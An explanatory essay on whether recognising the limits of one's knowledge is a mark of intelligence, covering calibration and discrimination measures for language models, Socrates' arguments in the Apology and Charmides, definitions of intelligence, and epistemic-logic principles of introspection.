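# Knowing what one does not know: whether it is a mark of intelligence, and how well language models do it

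## What it means to judge the limits of one's own knowledge

Metacognition is the ability to judge one's own knowledge or thinking and to act on that judgement. A student uses it to decide whether she has revised enough for an exam, and a doctor uses it to decide whether to refer a patient to a specialist. Psychologists began studying it seriously in the 1970s. Since about 2023, computer scientists have studied it in large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

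Does recognising the limits of its knowledge make a person or a machine more intelligent, as people have argued since Socrates, or merely more careful? This question is separate from the empirical one of how well language models judge what they know. Models could turn out to have a good deal of this ability, for example, even if it is only a modest skill. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a review of the research, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) call metacognition a "hallmark of intelligence" more or less in passing, but they find it unclear when and how far models have it, with results that differ from one kind of judgement to the next.

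### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that predicts text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one (usually with some randomness), adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. It learns these probabilities in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further, often on people's ratings of its answers, to follow instructions.

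At no point in this procedure does the model look up a fact and note whether it found an entry. As a result, Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) explain in *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for biologists, the same mechanism produces both true and invented content, and an invented citation reads as fluently as a real one.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Researchers call a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence a hallucination. Any one of these replies looks like a correct answer when read alone, but the disagreement among them is a sign that the model did not know the date. Whether a model can detect such signs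 and use them is a large part of the empirical question.

Many assistants now search the web or run code, which fills some of the gaps in their knowledge. But a model can still misread the page it finds, as Sharpton and colleagues point out, and something has to determine when a search is worth making.

### Monitoring and control

The terms for describing this kind of judgement come from the psychology of memory. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) split thinking into an object level, where remembering or reasoning happens, and a meta-level, which keeps track of what the object level is doing. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level. Control is the flow in the other direction, by which the meta-level starts, continues or stops activity at the object level. Either can happen without the other, and their example of monitoring without control is a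 time traveller who is allowed to watch history but not to interfere with it.

For a language model, monitoring means making an estimate, such as that an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Control is what the model then does in response. It may answer, abstain (decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know"), or seek help from a search, a tool, another model or a person. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular assistants what "PGGB" stands for, and each gave a different wrong expansion. Abstaining would have been better, and so would asking for more context, which is a simple form of seeking help.

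Failures of monitoring and failures of control need different remedies. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, and chose the tasks so that a model could do about half of them. The models' decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given their own estimates of success, but the estimates were too high, so the decisions were poor because of monitoring rather than control. Liu and colleagues describe studies with the opposite problem, in which a model had information that predicted its failures but did not adapt its behaviour.

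Abstaining does not prove that a system monitors its own knowledge. A program that answers "I don't know" to every question never states a falsehood, but it has no insight into what it knows. To judge monitoring, we have to check whether the questions a system declines are the ones it would have got wrong.

### Calibration and discrimination

To measure monitoring, researchers obtain a confidence level between 0 and 100% for each answer and compare it with whether the answer was correct. They can ask a language model to state its confidence, or calculate it from the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. These two methods measure different things, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns, so a finding about one may not hold for the other.

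Confidence can be good in two quite separate ways. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and success: of the answers that a well-calibrated system gives at 70% confidence, about 70% are right. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to the answers that are right than to those that are wrong. (Psychologists often call it metacognitive sensitivity.)

Suppose two systems, A and B, each know the answers to 60 of the same 100 questions and get the other 40 wrong if made to answer everything. A can tell which 60 it knows, so it states 100% confidence on those and 0% on the rest, while B cannot tell and states 60% every time. Both are perfectly calibrated, since A is always right at 100% and never at 0%, and B is right on 60% of the answers it gives at 60%. Only A can discriminate between its right and wrong answers. B's 60% is accurate, but it doesn't help anyone decide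 which answers to believe, or help B decide which questions to skip when wrong answers are penalized. An ordinary accuracy test would give both systems the same score. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), a set of tests for language models, starts from this criticism of accuracy tests.

Two measures recur throughout the research. Glenn Brier proposed the first, the Brier score, in 1950:

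Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − c)²

Here f is the confidence in an answer, c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the sum runs over all N answers. Lower scores are better. If an answer's true chance of being right is p, stating f gives an expected score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when f equals p. Overstating or understating confidence therefore raises the expected score. System A scores 0. For system B, each of the 60 right answers adds 0.16 to the sum and each of the 40 wrong ones adds 0.36, for an average of 0.24.

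The other measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of right answers whose confidence is above a threshold against the share of wrong answers above it, as the threshold moves from high to low. The area under it is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. System A scores 1, and System B scores 0.5, the value for pure chance, because every comparison is a tie.

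A third case shows how much the two measures can differ. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, imagine a woman who gets 60% of a general-knowledge quiz right. She gives each of her correct answers a 90% chance of being right and each of her wrong answers an 80% chance.

| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 |
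| System B | 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Fleming and Lau's quiz-taker | 90% | 80% | 0.262 | 1 |

The quiz-taker's Brier score is slightly worse than that of B, whose confidence does not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, but her AUROC is perfect. Fleming and Lau break the Brier score down into the variance of the outcomes plus the calibration error, minus a term called resolution. The variance is 0.24 for anyone with 60% accuracy. The calibration error is 0.262 for the quiz-taker and zero for A and B. Resolution, which measures how widely success rates differ between levels of confidence, is 0.24 for A and the quiz-taker and zero for B.

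Her fault is also much easier to fix than B's. Anyone who had seen a sample of her marked answers could read her "90%" as 100% and her "80%" as 0%, and her ratings would then match system A's as long as new questions followed the same pattern. Reinterpreting B's ratings this way wouldn't help, because B gives every answer the same one. This is a reason to care more about discrimination than calibration when asking whether a system has any information about its own ignorance.

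Summary figures can hide poor calibration. Many studies report overconfidence, which is the average confidence minus the share of right answers. If a system states 90% confidence on half the questions and 30% on the other half, and gets 60% right in each half, its overconfidence is zero. It is badly calibrated on both halves, but it is too confident on the first and equally underconfident on the second, so the errors cancel in the average.

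Comparing systems of different ability is even harder. A system that is right 95% of the time and always says "95%" has a Brier score of about 0.05, far better than B's, although it discriminates no better than B. AUROC ignores the general level of confidence, but it also varies with performance. Fleming and Lau give the extreme case of a person who performs a two-choice task at chance. Her correct answers are lucky guesses, so nothing in her thinking could distinguish them from her wrong ones. They recommend comparing a person's discrimination with that of an ideal observer who does equally well on the task, and call the ratio metacognitive efficiency. But Katyal and Fleming (2024) report in *The future of metacognition research* that later studies found the ratio still varies with performance and with how confident people tend to be.

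### Three objects of self-judgement

A, B and the quiz-taker all judge single answers. A system can also judge whether it will succeed at an upcoming task, or how capable it is overall. Being good at one of these judgments does not guarantee being good at the others.

It matters whether a judgement about a single answer comes before or after the answer. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, had ten models estimate their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them, so that their confidence would reflect whether they knew the answer rather than whether they could check one they had already given.

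A task such as writing or repairing a program may take many steps and use time or money before anyone learns how it turned out, so a judgement of whether one can do it is most useful before starting. This is hard to test in a language model, because a model that reasons at length may solve the task before predicting whether it can. To prevent this in their single-step coding tasks, Barkan and colleagues set the models' allowance for hidden reasoning to zero.

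Judgements of overall ability are beliefs such as "I am good at physics". The psychologist John Flavell called these metacognitive knowledge and distinguished them from the passing sense during a task that it is going well or badly. Each affects the other. In an example from Katyal and Fleming, a student loses confidence over one question in a physics exam, lowers her opinion of her ability in physics, and becomes less likely to study it again.

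There is experimental evidence that people can be good at one of these judgements and poor at another. In *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments* (Otomo and Kawachi, 2026), 26 participants looked for a higher-contrast patch among six striped ones, over 600 trials each. They rated their confidence before or after either a single trial or a run of five. Ratings given afterwards rose and fell with the individual's success, more closely for one trial than for five. For ratings given beforehand, this link was weak and not statistically significant. Yet participants with higher average confidence also performed better on average, whichever kind of rating they gave. They seem to have had some sense of how good they were at the task without being able to predict how the next trial would go.

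The participants in this experiment made their forecasts before they had seen the patches and had very little to go on, so the result does not show that prediction is always the weaker skill. A language model that predicts its success at a coding task has normally read the task. The experiment was also small, and it tested vision rather than knowledge. Still, it gives good reason not to assume that a result about one kind of self-judgement applies to another.

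Judgments of overall ability are the hardest of the three to score. Suppose a model estimates its accuracy in medicine at 80% and then gets 60%. It may have misjudged its medical knowledge in particular, or it may give high numbers for everything, and as Fleming and Lau argue, a single rating cannot distinguish the two. An examiner who asked for ratings in twenty subjects could at least check whether the model rated itself higher in the subjects where it did better.

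## The argument that recognising one's limits is a higher kind of intelligence

The argument goes back to Socrates' defence at his trial in Athens in 399 BC, which Plato presents in the *Apology* (1914 translation). Socrates faced charges of corrupting the young and not believing in the city's gods, and he used part of his speech to explain how he had gained a reputation for wisdom.

His friend Chaerephon had once asked the oracle at Delphi whether anyone was wiser than Socrates, and the priestess replied that no one was. This puzzled Socrates, who did not think he was wise at all but could not believe that the god was lying. So he went looking for someone wiser, to prove the oracle wrong.

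Socrates began with a public man who seemed wise to many people, and most of all to himself, but who proved not to be when questioned. He then went to the poets. Almost any bystander could explain their poems better than they could, yet they thought their poetry made them wise about other things too. Finally, he went to the craftsmen, who knew many things he did not, and he admits they were wiser than he was in that respect. But because they were good at their crafts, they also believed they were wise about the most important matters.

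Socrates says that neither he nor the public man knows anything worthwhile, but the public man thinks he does. Socrates claims only the advantage "that what I do not know I do not think I know either". The two know equally little about the world, but the public man also has a false belief about himself. The comparison is easy because he has no advantage over Socrates that could make up for it.

The craftsmen have more knowledge than Socrates, but he has fewer illusions about himself, so the comparison depends on which is worth more. Socrates says he would rather stay as he is than have both their knowledge and their folly, because he thinks the folly overshadows the knowledge. Someone who needed a ship built would probably choose the craftsman. Later in the speech, Plato has Socrates give an example of this folly. People fear death as if they knew it to be the greatest of evils, when for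 all they know it is the greatest of blessings. A mistake like that can shape a whole life, so avoiding it is arguably worth more than a craft.

The argument can be set out like this:

1. Everyone is ignorant of many things, including some of the most important.
2. If two people are equally ignorant of something, the one who recognises it is wiser than the one who thinks he knows.
3. On important matters, thinking that one knows when one does not is worse than lacking a skill.
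4. So a person who recognises his own ignorance is wiser than people who know more than he does but do not recognise theirs.

Few people would dispute the second premise, but it only separates people who are otherwise equal. Socrates also needs the third premise to rank recognising one's limits above having answers, and he gives much less support for it.

Asking for help plays no part in this argument. Socrates questioned the experts to test the oracle, and although he hoped to learn something from the poets, he did not hand a problem over to anyone. That step appears in another dialogue, Plato's *Charmides* (1927 translation), where Socrates imagines people who know what they know and what they do not. They would live without error, he says, because they would leave whatever they did not understand to those who did. This adds two more steps:

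5. A person who recognises that he lacks the knowledge for a task can find someone who has it and hand the task over.
6. So he will get better results than someone with the same knowledge who does not notice what he lacks.

The conclusion is now about results rather than wisdom. It also depends on being able to tell who has the knowledge, which Socrates argues in the same dialogue is much harder than it sounds.

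### The modern case for wise machines

Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent version of the argument in *Imagining and building wise machines*, an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. The group includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell and the psychologist Igor Grossmann. They argue that AI has become "increasingly smart" while its wisdom has lagged behind. By wisdom they mean what people rely on when calculation cannot settle a problem, for example because the values at stake have no common scale or the situation is unlike anything the person has met before.

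Like Nelson and Narens, they distinguish an object level from a level above it. Object-level strategies produce possible solutions. These strategies include rules of thumb, stories about how a situation is likely to unfold, and formal tools such as a medical risk score. They often conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost". Metacognitive strategies are ways of finding the information that object-level strategies need, choosing between those strategies and checking that the outcome makes sense. They include intellectual humility, or awareness of what one does and does not know, and willingness to defer to other people's expertise.

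Their example is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist who consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history. She recognises that she does not understand the symptoms, asks for her colleague's view, considers whether his expertise applies to this unusual patient, and adopts his view. Someone who asks for help also has to judge whether it is any good, and this third step is missing from the ancient argument.

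Johnson and colleagues expect four benefits from machines with this kind of metacognition:

- **Robustness.** They would be less confident in unfamiliar situations and would treat similar problems in similar ways.
- **Explainability.** People need metacognition to justify their decisions, so machines that had it could probably explain theirs better.
- **Cooperation.** They would be better at judging what their partners know and which messages to trust.
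- **Safety.** They could anticipate their own failures and recognise when the risk was high.

These are mostly predictions by analogy with people. Johnson and colleagues do not report an experiment comparing machines with and without wise metacognition, and they leave open where its benefits would be too small to justify the extra computation. The second benefit seems the least certain, because work they cite suggests that current models invent plausible explanations of their reasoning instead of observing it. If so, a system might produce better explanations without having more insight into its reasoning.

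They call all of this wisdom, and contrast it with abilities such as solving tricky integrals. In one way this weakens the claim that recognising one's limits is a kind of intelligence, since a system could be very smart, in their sense, without it. Most psychological accounts of wisdom also include concern for other people, which is not usually part of intelligence, so a swindler who knows exactly which questions would expose him would not count as wise, despite his excellent self-knowledge.

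The humility that Johnson and colleagues describe involves weighing several viewpoints on problems where values are at stake. They distinguish it from skills such as monitoring one's memory on tasks with clear right answers. Most research on calibration in language models concerns skills of this second kind, so a well-calibrated model could still be unwise.

But the first of the four benefits, coping with unfamiliar environments, is close to what many researchers mean by intelligence. Socrates also didn't distinguish being smart from being wise. He called the craftsmen wiser than himself simply because they knew their crafts. Whether the argument supports a claim about intelligence depends more on how one defines intelligence than on the word "wisdom".

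### Intelligence as achieving goals

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for what ten psychologists' definitions had in common and arrived at "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that acts, whether a person, an animal or a program. The definition is still under discussion, for instance in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026). Its mathematical form is:

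Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ is the intelligence of the agent π. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The sum covers all environments a computer could simulate and gives simpler ones more weight.

The formula does not refer to what happens inside the agent. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities an agent has, and require no particular ones. Self-knowledge therefore adds to intelligence if and only if it improves results.

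Systems A and B from the previous section each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, but only A can tell which 60. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, nothing for a wrong one and half a point for declining. A answers 60 questions, declines the other 40 and scores 80. B does best by answering everything, which earns 60. If the test gave nothing for declining, A's self-knowledge would give it no advantage, and both would score 60.

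How much more intelligent A is overall depends on how much weight environments like the first test receive, and researchers disagree about the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses judging intelligence by performance across many environments. But it rejects Legg and Hutter's reason for giving more weight to simple ones, which is Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best. Under a different weighting, recognising one's limits could matter much more or much less.

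A definition based on results might also seem to reward luck. A model that guesses someone's birthday correctly does better on that question than one that answers "I don't know". Legg and Hutter discuss a similar case, in which a man lays out twenty $10 notes and points to each in turn. The player gets the note if she says yes, and the man keeps it if she says no. After a few rounds, any sensible player will say yes every time. She doesn't know that the man will shoot her if she says yes in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive, but Legg and Hutter call this "dumb luck". They consider the intelligent action to be the one most likely to succeed given what the agent knows. By that standard, a lucky guess is no more intelligent than a well-judged "I don't know".

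### Intelligence as a set of abilities

Psychologists more often describe human intelligence as a collection of abilities. The most influential scheme is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which draws on more than a century of research on which test scores tend to rise and fall together. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces a list of sixteen broad abilities from this tradition, which includes fluid reasoning, short-term memory and even smell, but not metacognition.

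It is also missing from the ten abilities that Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took their framework from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and they treat avoiding hallucination as part of retrieving memories accurately.

This is weaker evidence against the argument than it may seem. Statistical analysis of test scores can only reveal abilities that the tests measure. Ordinary intelligence tests score people's answers but don't measure their confidence in them, so metacognition could be important and still not show up in the analysis.

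Google DeepMind's taxonomy of general intelligence, set out in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), includes metacognition as one of ten faculties, alongside perception, memory and reasoning. Metacognition covers knowing one's limitations, estimating the chance that an answer is right, noticing errors and changing strategy in response. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do, but they say that researchers still need to test how each faculty relates to real-world performance.

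Some descriptions of AGI go further and include metacognition in what it means to be general. Burnell and colleagues quote a 2007 book's description, which requires "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the "Levels of AGI" scheme that Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023 also includes metacognitive tasks among those that general systems should perform. The scheme's example is learning new skills, which a system could do well without being good at recognising its ignorance.

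None of these schemes ranks metacognition above the other abilities. Burnell and colleagues even suggest that knowing one's own abilities and limits could be a special case of knowing about the world. Metacognition is "higher" in the sense that it is about other thinking, but a film review is about a film, and that does not make the review better than the film. So on either approach to defining intelligence, recognising one's limits can be part of intelligence. The claim that it is a superior kind of intelligence needs a further argument, such as Socrates' third premise.

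### A system that always declines

A system that declines every question, as some small language models nearly do, gives no wrong answers, but nobody would call it clever for that. The obvious reply is that it fails to recognise what it does know. If it could have answered 60 out of 100 questions correctly, it was wrong to decline those 60.

Socrates cannot give this reply in the *Apology*, because he asks only that people not think they know what they do not. A stone meets that condition, since it does not think it knows anything. In the *Charmides*, Plato considers a better condition, which is to know both what one knows and what one does not. A system that declines questions it could have answered fails to meet it.

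Even the two-sided condition is not enough for intelligence. A system that knows nothing and therefore declines everything judges its own knowledge with perfect accuracy, but it is useless. Accurate self-judgement is informative only in a system that knows some things and not others. Socrates claimed to know practically nothing, but unlike the system that knows nothing, he could find the weak points in other people's claims, which takes considerable skill.

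### The objection in the *Charmides*

The two-sided condition comes from Critias, who is trying to define temperance, the Greek virtue of self-control and good sense. He calls it a science of itself and of all other sciences, where "science" means any body of expert knowledge. A temperate person would know what he knows and does not know, and could judge what others know and do not know.

Socrates doubts that such a science can exist. He points out that no one has a kind of sight that sees only other acts of seeing and no colours, and asks why there should be a knowledge that is only about knowledge. According to *Plato's Charmides* (2022), a commentary on the dialogue, the underlying disagreement is that Socrates thinks every science is about something other than itself and is useful for that reason, while Critias thinks temperance is useful because it is about knowledge.

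But Socrates sets this doubt aside and argues that the science would not help even if it existed. We know about health through medicine, and about building through the builder's art. Someone who had only the science of knowledge might be able to tell that he knew something, but not that what he knew was medicine. Nor could he tell a doctor from a quack, because he would have to question the man about health and disease and judge whether his statements were true and his treatments right, which only another doctor can do. The science therefore would not let people live happily by handing each task to whoever understands it, because they could not identify the right person.

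This is hard to reconcile with the *Apology*, where Socrates claims to know almost nothing and still exposes the ignorance of others. Rasmussen's doctoral thesis, *Resolving Inconsistencies in Plato* (2006), is about this apparent conflict.

The objection is partly right. Checking an answer often takes the same knowledge as producing it, so we should expect people to judge their own answers best in the subjects they know best. Recognising one's limits would then depend a good deal on knowledge of each subject, and would not be a single higher ability that applies to every subject.

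But some signs of ignorance can be recognised without expertise. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for the same person's birthday, anyone could see that at least two were wrong. A patient who gets contradictory diagnoses from two doctors can tell that at least one is wrong without having studied medicine, and can often see whether the doctors' previous patients recovered. The poets in the *Apology* revealed their ignorance by failing to explain their own work. These signs are fallible, because a quack can be consistent and many patients recover without treatment.

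Noticing one's own ignorance is also easier than identifying an expert. A person who has never studied medicine usually cannot think of a diagnosis, and that is enough to send him to a doctor, even if he cannot tell which doctor is best. The objection is stronger for someone who knows enough to produce an answer but too little to check it. Language models are often in this position, because they can write a fluent answer to almost any question.

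Socrates ends the dialogue with two more difficulties. The first is how anyone can know that he does not know something, since this seems to require knowing, in some way, a thing he does not know at all. Logicians have since proved formal results about knowledge of ignorance. The second is what Socrates calls his dream, in which he grants everything that Critias wants and nobody gets away with practising a trade he does not understand. People in the dream have better health, safer voyages and better shoes, but Socrates sees no proof that they are happy. For that they would need to know good from evil, which is a different kind of knowledge.

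He counts this against temperance, and it does suggest that recognising one's limits is not the whole of wisdom. But the dream is a success by Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, because its people achieve more of their goals in medicine, sailing, war and shoemaking, and the definition does not depend on whether those goals are worth having. The dream may therefore be a better argument for calling self-knowledge a part of intelligence than for calling it wisdom.

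### Whose intelligence asking for help shows

It is not obvious why Daphne should get the credit for a diagnosis that her junior colleague supplies. The same question arises when a language model looks up an answer on the web. Burnell and colleagues propose testing AI systems together with their built-in tools, partly because developers often do not disclose how the parts work. They acknowledge that this has a strange consequence, like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator.

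Hendrycks and colleagues are more critical of reliance on search, which they call a "capability contortion", meaning that a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. In their view, search hides two problems with memory: models cannot reliably retrieve the facts they learned in training, and they do not keep a lasting record of their experiences.

A system that looks up a fact has not remembered it, but deciding to look it up is a separate achievement. We can measure that achievement by giving two systems the same helper. Suppose A and B each know the answers to the same 60 of 100 questions, and can pass any question to an expert who is always right. A correct answer earns one point if it comes from the system and 0.8 if it comes from the expert. B cannot tell which questions it needs help with, so its best policy is to pass on all 100, for a score of 80. A passes on only the 40 it does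 not know. It earns 60 points from its own answers and 32 from the expert's, for a total of 92. Since the systems have the same knowledge and the same expert, the 12-point difference must come from A's ability to recognise its limits. This is true whether we credit the expert's answers to the expert alone or to the system and expert together.

Asking for help well also takes more than knowing when to ask. *HelpCoach* (2026), a study of students who use chatbots, describes a common mistake, pasting in the whole assignment. It hypothesises that to ask for the right help, students need to judge whether their question is specific enough, know what kinds of help they could request and decide which kind suits them. All three are abilities of the student, not the chatbot.

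A test based on the current taxonomies might miss this skill. Burnell and colleagues do not list help-seeking under metacognition. They classify tool use as a form of output, a category that covers carrying out an action but not deciding whether to attempt it.

### A system that knows everything

A system that knew everything would never need to ask for help or say "I don't know". If recognising one's limits were the highest form of intelligence, such a system would seem to lack it, which is absurd.

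Socrates says that only the god is really wise and that human wisdom is worth little or nothing, so recognising one's ignorance is the best that human beings can do. He avoids the absurd claim that this is better than actually knowing, but his conclusion is more modest as a result, because self-knowledge becomes a way of coping with ignorance.

Another reply is that intelligence is itself a way of coping with ignorance. Legg and Hutter say that it is not the ability to deal with a fully known environment, and in their formula an agent has to earn its reward without being told in advance which environment it is in. Their *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) includes a definition of intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. On this view, an all-knowing system is not a counterexample, because it has no use for intelligence.

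Real systems are far from that extreme, and more facts would not always bring them closer. A model could know every published fact and still need to ask what a user meant by "PGGB" or what had happened to a particular patient.

Still, the objection is right that self-knowledge becomes less useful as a system makes fewer mistakes. Suppose A and B both know a share p of the answers on the test that gives one point for a right answer and half a point for declining. A answers the questions it knows and declines the rest, so it averages p + (1 − p)/2 points per question. B has to treat every question alike, so it averages p if it answers them all and 1/2 if it declines them all. A's advantage over the better of B's two options is therefore the smaller of p/2 and (1 − p)/2.

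| Share of answers known (p) | A's average | B's average | A's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 95% | 0.975 | 0.95 | 0.025 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In this table, being able to tell what one knows is worth most to a system that knows about half the answers, and worth nothing to a system that knows all or none of them. The exact figures depend on the scoring. If a wrong answer can kill a patient, for example, even a system that is right 95% of the time can gain a great deal from knowing which 5% to leave to someone else.

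## What counts as knowing that one does not know

System A recognises what it does not know, according to the scores above. But people can fail to know something in several ways, some of which they cannot recognise.

Just after Abraham Lincoln's assassination in 1865, hardly anyone knew that he was no longer President. Williamson (2000), in *A State of Mind*, describes a well-informed citizen, N.N., who has not heard the news. N.N. reasonably but wrongly believes that Lincoln is President, and also believes that he knows it. Suppose a second citizen has heard an unconfirmed rumour of a shooting and suspends judgement, while a villager on another continent has never heard of Lincoln and so has never considered the question. None of the three knows whether Lincoln is President.

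Only the citizen who heard the rumour can recognise her ignorance at the time, because she has the question in mind and can see that her evidence does not settle it. N.N. also has the question in mind, but all his evidence points to the wrong answer. The villager cannot think "I don't know whether Lincoln is President" until someone asks him, whereas N.N., if asked, would confidently answer "yes".

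An unknown unknown is something a person or system does not know and is not aware of not knowing. The term covers both N.N., who needs evidence against his belief, and the villager, who needs someone to raise the question.

People can also think they are ignorant when they are not. *Very Improbable Knowing* (Williamson, 2013) discusses a well-known example in which an examinee answers questions on English history and believes he is guessing. His answers are right because he learned them in lessons he has forgotten taking. Philosophers disagree about whether he knows the answers. If he does, he is wrong to think he is ignorant.

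### Negative introspection

Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief, has a principle that would make all ignorance recognisable. If Kp means "the person knows that p", ¬ means "not" and → means "implies", the principle is:

¬Kp → K¬Kp

In words, if someone does not know that p, she knows that she does not know it. Logicians call this negative introspection.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives an example in which someone who does not know something knows that she does not know it. Zoe can hear a hen clucking in a yard that she cannot see. There may also be a dog in the yard, but it never barks. Her information leaves two possibilities open, a hen alone or a hen with a dog. In this logic, she knows whatever is true in every open possibility, so she knows that there is a hen but does not know that there is a dog. Her information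 would be the same in both possibilities, so in neither would she know that there is a dog. "Zoe does not know that there is a dog" is therefore true in every open possibility, which means that she knows it.

This reasoning assumes that Zoe has a complete overview of what her information rules out. Computer scientists and game theorists often make that assumption when they model ideally rational agents. N.N. lacks such an overview, because he thinks he has information that rules out Lincoln's death.

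The logician Wolfgang Lenzen made the conflict precise. His argument, as *Should Knowledge Entail Belief?* presents it, goes like this when applied to N.N.:

1. N.N. is certain that Lincoln is President, but Lincoln is not President.
2. Nobody can know something false, so N.N. does not know that Lincoln is President.
3. By negative introspection, he knows that he does not know it.
4. People believe what they know, so he believes that he does not know it.
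5. People who are certain of something are also certain that they know it, so he believes that he does know it.
6. N.N. therefore believes both a statement and its negation.

But N.N. is only out of date, not confused, so one of the assumptions must be wrong. Step 4 could fail only if N.N. knew he was ignorant without believing it, and step 5 seems right for anyone as sure as he is, so the assumption to reject is negative introspection. Kraus and Lehmann pointed out in 1986 that keeping all the assumptions would even make belief and knowledge the same thing, and nobody could then be certain of anything false.

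In a language model, the counterpart of N.N.'s belief is a wrong answer that the model gives consistently and with high confidence. N.N. needs a newspaper to correct his belief. Reflecting harder would not help, because he has already reasoned well from the information he has.

### Knowing without being able to know that one knows

False beliefs are one obstacle to judging one's own knowledge. Williamson argues that there is another, because a person can know something and still be unable to know that she knows it. This contradicts positive introspection, the principle that whatever we know, we know that we know (Kp → KKp).

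Williamson's argument starts with a simpler state, feeling cold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* describes a woman who feels freezing at dawn, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning she pays close attention to how she feels, but she cannot notice any change from one millisecond to the next. Williamson assumes that a person knows something only if her belief could not easily have been false, a condition philosophers call safety. So if the woman knows at one moment that she feels cold, she must still feel cold a millisecond later, because the two moments are almost exactly alike.

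Suppose a woman feels cold at dawn and hot at noon, and that whenever she feels cold, she knows it. If she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later, so she knows it then too. Repeating this step leads to the false conclusion that she feels cold at noon, so there must be some moment when she feels cold and cannot know it. Williamson applies the same reasoning to anything that people gain or lose gradually, including knowledge.

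Critics have mostly attacked the safety condition. Neta and Rohrbaugh imagine a man drinking pure water beside a woman who has just won the lottery. If she had lost, she would have poisoned his glass. He seems to know the water is pure, although his belief could easily have been false. *Are We Luminous?* defends Williamson, but argues that his reasoning also relies on an empirical assumption about how creatures like us form beliefs. If that is right, his reasoning may not apply to every machine.

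Williamson's later example of a clock shows that someone can know something even though, on her own evidence, she probably doesn't know it. The clock has no markings and a single hand that moves in one-minute steps. Suppose the hand is at 4:00 and an observer can place it to within five minutes. She knows the time is between 3:55 and 4:05. If the hand were at 4:01, she would know only that the time was between 3:56 and 4:06. For all she can tell, the hand could be in any of eleven positions, and 4:00 is the only one in which she would know that the time is between 3:55 and 4:05. So she does know it, but on her own evidence the probability that she knows it is 1 in 11. With smaller steps and the same eyesight, that probability can be as low as we like.

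The clock is also a counterexample to negative introspection that involves no false belief. If the hand is at 4:01, the observer does not know that the time is between 3:55 and 4:05, because for all she can tell it is 4:06. But for all she can tell it is 4:00, in which case she would know. So she does not know that she does not know. We should expect anyone with limited powers of discrimination to fail in this way near the limits of her knowledge, however careful she is.

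### Ignorance of one's own ignorance

The observer may be unable to know that she is in this position. *Ignorance of ignorance* (Fine, 2017) proves that, under certain assumptions, nobody can know of their own second-order ignorance.

Someone is ignorant whether p if she knows neither p nor its negation. She is second-order ignorant if she is ignorant whether she is ignorant whether p. With ∧ for "and", the definitions are:

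Ip = ¬Kp ∧ ¬K¬p

Second-order ignorance = IIp

Fine assumes that whatever people know is true, that positive introspection holds, and that people know all logical truths and everything that follows from what they know. These are the assumptions of a system that logicians call S4. The core of the proof has four steps:

1. Anyone who is second-order ignorant is also ignorant. If she were not, she would know the answer. By positive introspection she would know that she knew it, so she would know that she was not ignorant.
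2. Since she is ignorant, and does not know whether she is, she is ignorant without knowing it. Fine calls this Rumsfeld ignorance, after the US defense secretary who made "unknown unknowns" famous.
3. Nobody can know that they are in this condition. To know "I am ignorant whether p, and I do not know that I am", she would have to know the first half, and then the second half would be false.
4. If she knew that she was second-order ignorant, she would also know what follows from it, including her Rumsfeld ignorance. Step 3 rules this out.

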